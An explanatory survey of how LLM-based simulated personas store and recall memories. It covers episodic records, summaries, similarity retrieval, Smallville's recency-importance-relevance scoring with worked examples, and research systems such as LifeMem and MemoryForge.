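# Memory and state in simulated personas: episodic records, decay, limited recall and audits

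## What does it mean for a simulated persona to remember something?

A simulated persona is a character that a computer program plays using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Researchers use personas as residents of virtual towns, mock patients and students, test users for software, and stand-ins for study participants. A persona agent is the model and the surrounding software, which together act as one particular person over time. Most uses require the character to have a past, so a character who met a neighbour on Tuesday should know her on Wednesday.

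The model supplies no such past. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so every request to the model, or call, starts from the same weights. Lin (2026) makes this point in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against the common belief that chatbots learn from their conversations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes a call as p_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to a continuation y given a prompt x. Earlier calls enter the formula only if their contents are copied into x. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that chat products give users a sense of continuity by inserting the earlier conversation into each new request or by keeping separate memory modules.

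A persona's past can be stored as text that software supplies again at each call, or as changes to the model's weights from further training. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third form, latent memory, which carries over the model's internal numerical representations instead of words. The personas discussed below rely on text.

### Writing, retrieving, answering

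A model's context window is the text it can read in a single call, measured in tokens of about four characters each. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens. A persona that runs for days produces more text than that. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that models also use material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end, so a larger window postpones the problem without removing it.

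The usual remedy is a memory store, a database outside the model that holds the persona's records. The best-known example is in *Generative Agents*, in which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a virtual town of 25 characters run on an early version of ChatGPT. They first considered condensing all of a character's experiences into one summary. They asked Isabella, who runs the town's café, what she was passionate about. She gave a bland reply about events and cleanliness when the model was given a summary of this kind, but a specific one about making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party when it was given a few selected records.

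One scene from Smallville shows the whole cycle. John Lin, a pharmacist, comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden.

1. Writing: the software adds this observation to John's store, with the time.
2. Retrieving: it searches the store for John's relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing, and has the model condense the results. Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden while he thinks about music.
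3. Answering: it places those lines in a prompt with a description of John, the date and the observation, and asks the model what John would say. The model produces a friendly question about the composition.

John's question then counts as an event for Eddy. The software searches Eddy's store, and the cycle runs again from his side.

Du states the cycle in two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

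Here M is the store at step t, x is the new input, and g is the persona's current goals. R reads from the store, and π, normally the language model, chooses the action a. U then updates the store using the input, the action, the environment's response o and any reward signal r. In the first line, the model receives only R(M, x), a selection from the store. Because the second line includes a, the persona can later recall something it said, whether or not it was true. U may summarize, merge or delete entries as well as add them, so a single bad write can affect many later steps.

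The model receives a persona's memories as ordinary text. A prompt reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) contains a block of notes, the most relevant first, each with its content, keywords, tags and context. It also contains an instruction to use the notes naturally in the reply and not to list them. This instruction is a large part of why the character seems to simply recall something.

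### Four things that "remembers" can mean

Take an invented case. Marcus is a persona in a simulated street. On Tuesday evening his neighbour Dana mentions over the fence that she has a job interview on Friday at the local hospital. On Saturday another resident asks Marcus how Dana is getting on. "Marcus remembers the interview" could then mean any of the following:

- the event happened in the simulation: Dana said the words, and Marcus was there;
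- the software wrote a record of it to Marcus's store;
- retrieval placed that record in the context window for Saturday's call;
- Marcus said it.

Even when an event did happen, a persona's memory store may not keep it. Many systems save a summary of a conversation and discard its wording. Tuesday's chat might be saved as "Marcus and Dana talked about the hedge and her week", which leaves the interview they discussed in the simulation's log but not in Marcus's store. Partial losses are harder to notice. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" shrinking to "allergic to peanuts". In one failure it records, a character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation reaches 8 out of 10. The stored notes kept the figures and a link to motivation but lost the threshold.

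Now suppose the record is intact. On Saturday the software searches with the question "How is Dana getting on?" and takes the five best matches, which are about Dana's hedge, Dana's cat and a parcel the persona once took in for her. The interview is still in the database, but it isn't among the matches, so it can't affect the reply. Something similar happened in Smallville when a resident named Tom was asked about the Valentine's Day party. He said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at it. The search had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

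Even when retrieval succeeds, the answer may omit the interview. The model may overlook the record or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Or it may be playing Marcus well, if his description makes him discreet about other people's affairs. An observer who sees only the reply "She's fine, I think" cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the search failed or the record never existed.

A persona can also say things with no record behind them. Marcus might report that the interview went well when nobody has told him so. In Smallville, Isabella knew that a resident named Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Park and colleagues therefore checked "yes" answers against the characters' stored memories. When they asked all 25 characters about Isabella's party, 13 knew of it, and each one's store contained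 the dialogue that had brought the news. They ran the same check on 453 answers about whether one character knew another and found six with no supporting record. These rates of invention are low, but they come from short yes-or-no questions over two simulated days, which leave less room for made-up detail than an open conversation.

Two groups have measured which step of remembering tends to fail. For each missing fact, Garg and colleagues check in order whether any trace of it is in the store, whether the critical detail survived, whether the fact was among the records retrieved, and whether the model used it. Across four memory systems, almost all failures came from summaries that dropped details or searches that missed the fact. Facts were rarely absent from the store entirely, except in Mem0, which failed to save every detail of long texts. Models failed to use a retrieved record even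 less often. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed with human labels 98.4% of the time on a sample.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested nine combinations of methods for writing and retrieving memories on 1,540 questions about long conversations. Retrieval failed on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while failures to use what had been retrieved occurred on only 4% to 8%. However, the retrieval failures include cases in which the store never held enough detail, so these figures don't distinguish a bad search from a bad write. Comparing the methods is more informative, because changing the retrieval method moved accuracy by 14 to 23 points, while changing the writing method moved it by 3 to 8.

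Both studies suggest that when a persona fails to mention something, it is most likely because the model never received it. But they tested plain questions with correct answers, where nothing called for withholding the answer. A persona in character may have reasons to withhold something, so the gap between what retrieval supplies and what the persona says should be wider in a simulation than in these tests.

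### Episodes, facts and hidden states

A store holds two broad kinds of record, episodic and semantic. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, the recollection of particular events from one's own past with their time and place, from semantic memory, the general knowledge a person holds without recalling when they learned it. Recollection in his sense involves a feeling that the event is past. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the vocabulary of current systems to this distinction. In software, however, an episodic record is only an entry with a time and circumstances attached.

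An episodic record describes a particular event, such as "On Tuesday at six, Dana said she has an interview at the hospital on Friday", while a semantic record states a general fact, such as "Dana is looking for work". Semantic records often condense several episodes. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and a system derives the general record that this user prefers day, month, year. The general record is short and easy to find, but it no longer shows when anything happened or who said it, unless the software keeps links to the episodes.

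Some semantic records don't come from any episode in the simulation. Each Smallville character began with a paragraph of description, which the software split into separate initial memories. One of John Lin's was that he loves his family, and another was that he thinks his neighbour Sam is a kind man. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a short file with a character's name, age, traits and way of life that goes into every prompt. Because this file doesn't have to be retrieved, a persona can forget the party and still know its own name.

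A persona may also have a latent state, meaning goals, beliefs, moods or intentions that do not show in its words and actions. Suppose Marcus has applied for the same hospital job and has decided not to tell Dana. Unlike a human, a simulated Marcus needs this secret written down somewhere, because the next call to the model starts afresh. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can maintain a state that the prompt never contains. In one test, the model had to follow a mathematical magic trick by tracking a hidden number through a series of operations. The study covered 17 leading models of the time and found that greater scale did not eliminate the failures.

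Remembering a plan changes what a persona does. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model receives only a student's background and the time of day, and the student, Klaus, eats lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. Each choice is sensible on its own. When the software also stores a plan for the afternoon and retrieves it along with his other records, he eats once and goes to the library.

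A persona can also seem to remember things that the model learned in training, which no memory store controls. A Smallville resident named Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the model's training text contains a famous economist of that name. Deleting records from Yuriko's store would not have prevented this, since none of them contained the claim.

### Remembering like a person, remembering for a person

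How much a persona should remember depends on its purpose. One that simulates a person should recall about as much as that person would. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found that models serving as simulated users recall far more than real users. Fifty people could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model tested repeated twenty without error. In a trial with reading material for students, standard models predicted that the students would answer every question correctly. Such a simulation can't help a teacher choose between two texts, because both appear to work perfectly.

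An assistant, by contrast, should recall what its user needs, including things the user has forgotten. Such memory is now common in commercial products; *PromptPET* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among them, and notes that systems differ in whether they summarize past conversations, extract facts from them or retrieve selected exchanges. Du remarks that a scheduling assistant should never have to ask for a birthday twice, and that for a medical assistant a missing allergy record could be life-threatening. More recall is not always better, because an assistant also fails if it keeps an outdated preference or something its user asked it to delete. Its memory should still be judged by what the user needs, regardless of the limits of human memory.

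The same design can therefore be right for one purpose and wrong for the other. Dana's own assistant works well if it stores exactly what she said about the interview and can find it three months later. But Marcus no longer resembles a neighbour if he can recite the day, the hour and her phrasing after that long. Letting old records fade would make Marcus more realistic, but it might cause Dana to miss an appointment.

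This also affects how far one can rely on published test scores. Garg and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues count every forgotten fact as an error, which is correct for an assistant. Rajiv, a painter in Smallville, had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but when asked about the election he replied that he had not been following it too closely. Park and colleagues list this as a retrieval failure, which it was as a matter of engineering, but a busy painter might well say the same thing. Whether it makes for a good simulation depends on whether a person in Rajiv's position would have forgotten the news, which had no bearing on why the search missed it.

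## Which kinds of memory can a persona be given, and what does each add?

A persona's past can be stored in forms ranging from a bare description to changes in the model's weights. The table lists six options, starting with the simplest. Many systems combine them. For example, Smallville's characters had descriptions, dated records and stored plans.

| Option | Stored material | What the model receives | Typical failure | Cost | Ease of inspection |
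|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | A short profile | The same profile at every call | Stereotyped answers, no past | Lowest | Complete: one short text |
| Full transcript | Everything said and done | All of it, or the latest part that fits | Overlooked details; loss of the oldest part | Rises with every event, at every call | Complete but long; hard to tell which lines mattered |
| Running summary | One text, rewritten periodically | The summary and the latest exchanges | Details vanish for good | Short prompts, plus a model call per rewrite | Easy to read, but losses show only beside the transcript |
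| Retrieval by similarity | Original records and a search index | The k closest matches | A relevant record ranks too low | Short prompts, plus a search per call | Good, if the software logs each search |
| Episodic records with decay | Dated events | The top matches after age lowers some scores | An old but important event drops out | As for retrieval, plus dating and scoring | Good, if the log includes times and scores |
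| Memory in the weights | Numbers altered by training | No text; the model itself differs | Events blur or overwrite one another | Training per persona and per update | Poor: an observer can only ask questions |

### When a description is enough

A persona without a memory store gets the same description at every call, followed by the current question. This suits one-off survey answers, because each answer depends only on the description, the question and the model. If the persona could read its earlier answers, it might adjust later ones to fit them, and a researcher could no longer treat the answers as separate observations.

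Memory carried between trials can also distort an experiment. Suppose Marcus reads a job advertisement that states a salary, and in a later trial reads the same advertisement without one. If he remembers the first version, his second reaction no longer isolates the effect of omitting the salary. Starting each trial from only the persona description prevents this. Earlier questions do affect how human participants answer later ones, however, so a study of question order has to include the earlier questions in the prompt.

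A persona without memory also serves as a baseline for other designs. *FinPerMA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether financial assistants can keep track of 276 invented investors whose preferences change in response to events such as market crashes. Seven leading models answered 18% to 31% of the questions correctly with no history, and 40% to 47% with the complete dialogues. Most questions offered six options, so guessing would get about 17% of those right. Without the baseline, a reader might credit memory for answers that the models could reach by guessing or from general knowledge.

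Personas given only a description tend to be types instead of individuals. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model the demographic profiles of 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They sorted the people and personas into three socioeconomic groups and computed a silhouette score, which is near 0 when the groups' answers overlap and near 1 when each group forms a tight cluster. The people scored −0.02 and the personas 0.19, so class was more closely tied to answers among the personas than among the people. The personas ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and larger models may behave differently.

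### Transcript, summary or search

The obvious way to give a persona a past is to send the model the full history, but reported results vary widely. *Synthius-Mem* (2026), which presents a competing memory system, reports that a model with the full transcript answered 85% of questions about conversations of roughly 25,000 tokens. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found only 22% on another test, with histories capped at 100,000 tokens. Length is a likely reason for the gap, but the tests also used different questions and answering models, and the cap removed the oldest turns from any longer history.

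A running summary keeps the prompt short. *Synthius-Mem* tested a version in which a model repeatedly condensed its previous summary and the new turns into a summary of about 2,500 tokens, under instructions to preserve facts, names, dates and relationships. With this summary and the latest 500 tokens of dialogue, the model answered 28% of the questions, compared with 31% when it received only the last 20 turns. Each summary is built from the previous one, so a detail lost once can't return. The test used only one summarizing prompt and was run by the developers of a rival method, so another prompt might well do better.

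Retrieval by similarity searches the original records without changing them. An embedding model turns each record and the current question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software retrieves the records whose numbers are closest to the question's. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, replacing the full history with ten retrieved turns raised the score from 22% to 78%. Six systems that first summarize, extract or link information scored between 46% and 64%, although building their stores could take hours per conversation. With a weaker embedding model, the retrieval score fell to 63%, just below the best of the six.

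The researchers then gave all the systems the same search methods and the same amounts of text, and searching the raw history still did best overall. The more elaborate stores did better on some kinds of question. In one comparison, they were better at recognizing that the history didn't contain an answer, by 77% to 70%, but the test had only 30 questions, so the difference was two questions.

Facts are also easier to preserve than signs of what someone wants. In *FinPerMA*, similarity search recovered 88% of the improvement that the full dialogues brought, using about 1,400 tokens per question instead of 12,800. Memobase, a system that condenses conversations into a user profile, matched similarity search on multiple-choice questions but scored 51% on open-ended ones, compared with 66% for the search. An investor who says she can't repeat her 2015 mistake states a fact and reveals something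 about her attitude to risk, but a profile may keep only the fact.

### What memory added in Smallville

Park and colleagues measured what their characters gained from memory by removing parts of it. After two simulated days, they asked each character 25 questions about itself, people and events it should remember, its plans, its reactions to surprises, and its opinions of others. They asked the same questions of three versions of each character with less access to its stored memories. The first lacked reflections, the general conclusions that the model draws from stored events and saves as new memories. The second lacked reflections and plans, and the third had no stored memories. Crowdworkers also watched a replay of each character's life and wrote answers in that character's voice.

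One hundred human evaluators ranked the five sets of answers by how believable they were. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed for video-game players. A higher rating means that evaluators ranked a condition above the others more often.

| Condition | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
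| Crowdworkers writing in character | 22.95 |
| No memory | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the characters without memory. The answers show what each part contributed. Without stored records, an animator named Abigail denied knowing Rajiv, whom she had met. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, but without reflections she didn't know what to give him for his birthday. With reflections, she suggested books about music composition because he was interested in mathematical music.

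Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the ratings of the full system and those of a version with no memory. The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as evaluators make more comparisons, so the figure does not show how strongly people preferred one answer to another. The reduced versions also drew on memories from a run of the full system. A town run for two days without plans or reflections would have had a different history, and the researchers expect that the true differences are larger.

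These results come from characters that ran on GPT-3.5, because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation, so they don't show how much a current model would gain from the same records. The evaluators could also read a character's whole memory store, which made it easy to reward answers that drew on it. The only answers written by people ranked fourth of five, so a high believability rating did not mean that an answer read like something a person wrote, although the paid crowdworkers who wrote those answers may have put less effort into the role than an actor would.

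### Life events in a store and in the weights

The team that found clustered answers among profile-only personas also built a remedy, LifeMem. It gives each persona two memories of the same life. One is a store of dated events, from which the software retrieves five for each question, with some preference for recent ones. The other is an adapter, a small set of additional weights that training fits to those events. The adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves an original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

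W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

Here the rank, r, is the smaller dimension of A and B, and α scales their effect. LifeMem uses a rank of 8. At that rank, A and B together hold about 65,000 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, compared with 16.8 million in the original, so it is practical to keep a separate pair for every persona.

The events come from Understanding Society, a survey that has followed British households since 2009. The researchers sampled 100 of the 14,104 people who took part in all fifteen waves. They used demographic answers to build profiles, and answers about work, housing, health and family to build memories. They excluded the final test questions from both. At each wave, every new event becomes two training examples. One pairs the survey question with the respondent's answer, and the other has the model restate the event in the first person. Training also repeats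 up to four older events at reduced weight, so that learning new events doesn't erase earlier ones. Updating one persona for one wave takes 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor.

The main measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the share of people who chose each answer, P, with the share of personas who chose it, Q:

KL = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the shares match. The table gives the averages for three small models.

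| What the persona had | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even a profile | 15.37 | 15.49 | 16.00 |
| Profile | 7.15 | 6.83 | 5.32 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 5.57 | 4.73 | 3.78 |
| Profile and five relevant events from their own | 5.29 | 4.33 | 3.55 |
| Profile and full history, as far as it fitted | 4.93 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| LifeMem | 3.45 | 1.97 | 2.69 |

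LifeMem came closest to the human answers on all three models, and two further samples of 100 respondents gave the same result. Its adapter and its store both helped. On Ministral, removing the adapter raised the divergence from 1.97 to 3.85, and removing the store raised it to 2.44.

In the row for other people's lives, five events from strangers produced 84% to 87% of the improvement that a persona got from five relevant events of its own. Most of the benefit of retrieval on this measure therefore came from having varied detail in the prompt, regardless of whose life it described.

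Anything that makes personas differ from one another reduces the penalty for missing answers that people chose, whether or not the personas differ in the right way. If a fifth of the people chose an answer and none of 100 personas did, that answer alone adds about 4.7 to the divergence, because the formula divides by a share of almost zero. The personas in the top row all received the same prompt, with random sampling switched off, so they would all give the same answer to a question.

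The adapter's contribution is similarly uncertain. Half of its training examples are survey questions with a real respondent's answers, so it may have learned how people tend to fill in surveys as well as what happened to that respondent. The control with strangers' events changed only the prompt, so it did not test whether an adapter trained on a stranger's answers would have done as well.

The researchers also checked whether the personas' answers changed from wave to wave as people's did, and LifeMem again came closest. But this test also compares whole populations, so if two personas swapped all their answers, neither the divergence in the table nor the measure of change would change. The results support using LifeMem to reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, but they do not show that a persona answers like the person whose life it was given. Wang and colleagues warn that these agents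 "are not digital replicas" and should not inform consequential decisions about individuals.

Memory in the weights also has practical drawbacks. It requires a model whose weights the researcher can train, which rules out many commercial models. It's hard to correct because no entry in the adapter corresponds to a particular event. The LifeMem team withholds the adapters of individual respondents because they may contain memorized personal information, which nobody can detect by reading the adapters.

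### An invented lifetime

Most personas have no survey history to draw on. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) starts from a short description, such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York", and has a model invent the life that led up to it. The software first infers where and when the person grew up and who their relatives were. It then plans milestones and periods of life that lead to the required identity, and writes memories at three levels of detail: summaries of whole periods, habits, and single scenes with dialogue and private thoughts. It creates no memories from before the age of three, in line with research on childhood amnesia, and sets most detailed scenes within the last five years. When the persona answers a question, the software retrieves relevant memories.

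In the PersonaGym benchmark, 200 personas answer 10,000 questions, and two language models score the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-5.4-Mini playing the personas, MemoryForge averaged 4.61 on it, compared with 4.14 for the original short description, or flat card. A free-form life story, the best of four longer kinds of profile, averaged 4.35.

| PersonaGym measure, GPT-5.4-Mini | Flat card | MemoryForge |
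|---|---|---|
| Expected action | 4.64 | 4.90 |
| Justification of actions | 4.51 | 4.81 |
| Consistency with the persona | 4.32 | 4.55 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.27 | 4.26 |
| Toxicity control | 4.97 | 4.52 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 4.61 |

Most of the gain is in linguistic habits, meaning whether the persona talks the way such a person would. Without that measure, the average advantage over the flat card shrinks from 0.47 to 0.09. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the flat card already scored 4.37 on linguistic habits, and the overall advantage was only 0.17. An invented past seems to help most when a model would otherwise use its default voice.

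The lower score for toxicity control, which measures whether a persona stays civil under provocation, is harder to interpret. In one example, a stranger at a festival mocks a 57-year-old Texan truck driver's favourite singer. With the flat card, the driver says that different people like different things. With MemoryForge, he looks the stranger in the eye and tells him to keep walking if he can't say something decent. Tang and Guo see a trade-off between lifelike behaviour and caution. A real truck driver might answer that way, but the benchmark has no answers from real truck drivers to compare, so it can't show whether the reply is more realistic or just ruder.

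A second benchmark, SimulatorArena, does include conversations with real users. A language model tries to tell these from simulated conversations, and the score is the distance in percentage points between its accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing, so lower is better. With GPT-5.4-Mini, MemoryForge scored 0.98, the flat card 4.90, and the longer profiles between 10.8 and 22.5. All the reported scores are odd multiples of 1/102, as they would be if each came from 51 judgements. If so, MemoryForge and the flat card differ by only two judgements. The longer profiles did more clearly worse, and Tang and Guo suggest that the added material conflicted with descriptions that experts had already written with care.

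### Is a consistent persona a realistic one?

A high PersonaGym score means the judges thought an answer fit the persona's description. It can't show that the answer matches a real person's, because the personas have no real counterparts. MemoryForge produces one of many lives that would fit the same description, and the judges have no reason to prefer it to another that fits equally well.

This matters when the description belongs to a real study participant. Tang and Guo point out that a cautious person who was defrauded by a friend acts differently from one who grew up in a risk-averse household. Suppose a participant is described only as cautious, and the software invents a memory of the fraud. The persona may then refuse to lend a friend money, cite the fraud as its reason, and score well for justifying its actions. If the real participant is cautious because of her upbringing and lends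 to friends freely, the invented memory has made the simulation more coherent but less accurate. With only the description, the model might have given a less definite answer.

A test of likeness would have to compare each persona with a particular person. A researcher could give each persona its own respondent's history, then swap in the history of a stranger of the same age, sex and occupation, and count how often each version matches the respondent's real answers. If the stranger's history worked as well, the memory would be adding plausible variety but no information about the individual. The data behind LifeMem would allow this comparison because they include each respondent's answers to the questions the researchers held back.

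## How does a structured episodic memory work, step by step?

Many designs that give a persona dated memories start from Smallville's memory store, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. It is a list of records in plain English. The rules for ranking the records are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see how a designer's choices affect what a character appears to remember.

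### Writing a record

Each record consists of a text, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. The most basic kind is an observation, something the character did or perceived. Isabella's observations might include that she is setting out pastries, that Maria is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. At each step of the simulation, the town's server sends each character information about the people and objects within a preset visual range, and the software records it. The software records both trivial and important events, so the selection happens at retrieval.

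The software also gives each new record an importance rating by prompting the model to score how poignant the event is from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth and making a bed as examples of a 1, and a break-up and a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model returned 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date.

The software gets this rating only once, when it creates the record. A dull chat with a stranger therefore keeps its low rating even if the character learns a week later that the stranger is running for mayor. Poignancy also differs from usefulness. A character may need to remember when a shop closes, even though the fact has no emotional weight. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the scheme to agents that write software, and instead has the model rate how relevant an item will be to later work.

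### Ranking the records

When a character has to act or answer, the software turns the situation into a query and gives every record three scores:

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of game hours since the record was last retrieved.
- Importance is the rating from 1 to 10.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the query. For two lists of numbers a and b, it equals (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

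Importance runs up to 10 while the other two scores rarely exceed 1, so adding them directly would let importance dominate. The software therefore rescales each score across all the records, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

scaled score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

It then adds the scaled scores, each multiplied by a weight α:

total = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

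Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The software puts as many of the highest-ranked records in the prompt as fit in the context window.

For example, a classmate asks Nina, an invented schoolgirl, what to study for a chemistry test. Her memory store holds three records: today's breakfast, her best friend's break-up a week ago, and yesterday's chemistry class. The software has not retrieved any of them before, so each record's time since last retrieval equals its age.

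| Record | Age in hours | Importance | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Break-up | 168 | 8 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Chemistry class | 24 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.14 |

For the class, the unscaled recency is 0.995²⁴, or 0.887. The breakfast scores 0.995 and the break-up 0.431, so the class's scaled recency is (0.887 − 0.431) / (0.995 − 0.431) = 0.81. The class ranks first by a wide margin, although it is neither the newest record nor the most important. The order would hardly matter with three short records, which would all fit in the prompt, but it matters when the store holds thousands and most have to be left out.

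Other weights produce other winners from the same records:

| Weights for recency, importance and relevance | Breakfast | Break-up | Chemistry class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | **2.14** |
| 1, 3, 1 | 1.00 | **3.25** | 2.81 |
| 10, 1, 1 | **10.00** | 1.25 | 9.41 |
| 0.5, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 2.75 | **4.07** |

If the other weights stay at 1, the break-up ranks first once the importance weight passes about 2.3, and breakfast ranks first once the recency weight passes about 6.9. The last row uses the weights that *Measure Before You Manage* chose for coding agents, which favour relevance. With the weights in the second row, Nina would keep thinking about her friend while her classmate talks about chemistry, which is believable but should be a deliberate choice by the designer.

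An exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* does this by adding a fourth term for emotional tone. The term scores the strength of a memory's emotion from 0 to 1 and multiplies that score by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. If Nina's break-up is negative with a strength of 1 and the class is neutral, the break-up's total rises to 2.75 and overtakes the class's, with all the weights still at 1.

Little evidence supports any particular set of weights for a simulated person. The believability tests in Smallville never varied the weights, so they don't show whether equal weights rank memories well. Park and colleagues list tuning the three scores as future work.

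Because scaling depends on the whole set of records, a new record can reorder old ones. Suppose Nina also has a 100-hour-old letter offering her a place to study chemistry at college, with an importance of 10 and a similarity of 0.85. The letter comes first with 2.31. It also widens the ranges used to scale importance and relevance, so the break-up falls from 1.25 to 0.98 and drops below breakfast, although neither record has changed. If all the records have the same value on some score, the formula would divide by zero, so *Measure Before You Manage* uses 0.5 instead. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for simulations, also uses the middle of the range.

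The other side effect comes from the time of last retrieval. Suppose the prompt has room for two records and the software retrieves the class and the break-up, so both now count as recent. If the classmate asks again an hour later, the class scores 2.33, the break-up 2.25 and breakfast 0. A memory that gets into one prompt is therefore more likely to get into the next, and a researcher who questions a persona through its normal retrieval system changes what it will recall afterwards.

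### Reflection and its evidence

A character with only observations to draw on cannot generalize. Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, he chose Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbor, whom he met most often but only in passing. To reach a better answer, the model would have to connect separate observations of Klaus spending hours on his research and Maria working hard on hers, and infer that they have this in common.

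The software produces reflections of this kind periodically:

1. It adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150.
2. It shows the model the character's 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. One might be what topic Klaus is passionate about.
3. It uses each question as a query and retrieves relevant records, which can be older than the latest 100 and can include earlier reflections.
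4. It numbers the retrieved statements and asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the statements behind it.
5. It saves the insights as new records, with pointers to the records that the model cited.

One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". Klaus chose Maria when his memory store included reflections.

Characters reflect more often on eventful days because reflection starts when their event ratings total more than 150. That takes 76 events rated 2, but only 19 rated 8. In Smallville, characters reflected two or three times a day. A model that rated the same events higher would make characters reflect more often, so replacing the model can change how a persona forms opinions even if the rest of the software stays the same.

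Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form trees. The lowest level contains observations, such as Klaus reading a book on gentrification or talking to a librarian about his project, and higher levels are increasingly abstract. A reader can follow the pointers from a broad claim about Klaus down to the events beneath it. The pointers record what the model cited when it wrote the claim, but the cited events may not justify it, because the model can overgeneralize or cite the wrong record. A later reflection may then build on the mistake.

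### Why plans go into the same store

A plan in Smallville is a record with a place, a start time and a duration, such as three hours of reading and note-taking at Klaus's desk from nine in the morning. The software first has the model sketch the day in five to eight parts, based on a description of the character and a summary of the previous day. It then divides these parts into hours, and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. If an event calls for a reaction, the software rewrites the plan from that moment on.

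Storing plans alongside observations and reflections lets a single search return all three. When the model generates Klaus's action for half past twelve, the search results can show that lunch was due at noon, that he has a paper to finish, and that he cares about it. A separate calendar could hold the same appointments, but the software would need another rule for when to consult it.

The Valentine's Day party shows why a character needs a plan as well as a memory of an event. Isabella invited twelve characters, and five came. Three of the other seven said they had conflicting commitments. The remaining four could recall the invitation in an interview and expressed interest, but they had made no plan to go that day, and the invitation had no effect on their behaviour.

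A shared store also needs to keep intentions apart from events. "Klaus works on his paper at the library at one" could be something he intends to do, something he did, or part of a plan he abandoned. If the software doesn't label the record as one of these, the model may treat an intention as an event and have Klaus describe work he never did.

### Different weights for different tasks

*UXAGENT* (2025) describes UXAgent, a system that tests websites with simulated users. These users need both fast reactions and considered opinions, so the system runs two loops in parallel. The fast loop reads the page, plans and clicks, while the slow loop reflects on the session. Both loops write to and read from one memory stream, but each module has its own weights for recency and relevance. Modules in the fast loop favour recency, because the next click depends mainly on what is now on the page, and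 those in the slow loop favour relevance.

The system also multiplies the sum of the three weighted scores by a type weight, which depends on whether the record is an observation, action, plan or thought. If plans have a type weight of 2 and observations a weight of 1, a plan with a sum of 1.10 scores 2.20 and ranks above Nina's chemistry class at 2.14. Multiplying works better here than adding a fixed bonus, because a plan that scores close to zero on all three scores stays near the bottom.

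Importance is also defined differently here, as how closely a record fits what the simulated user came to do, so someone shopping for a sofa mostly ignores advertisements. Only the slow loop calculates importance, and retrieval ignores it for new records until that loop has run. This saves time. A step takes about 8 seconds, compared with about 15 for a system built like Smallville's.

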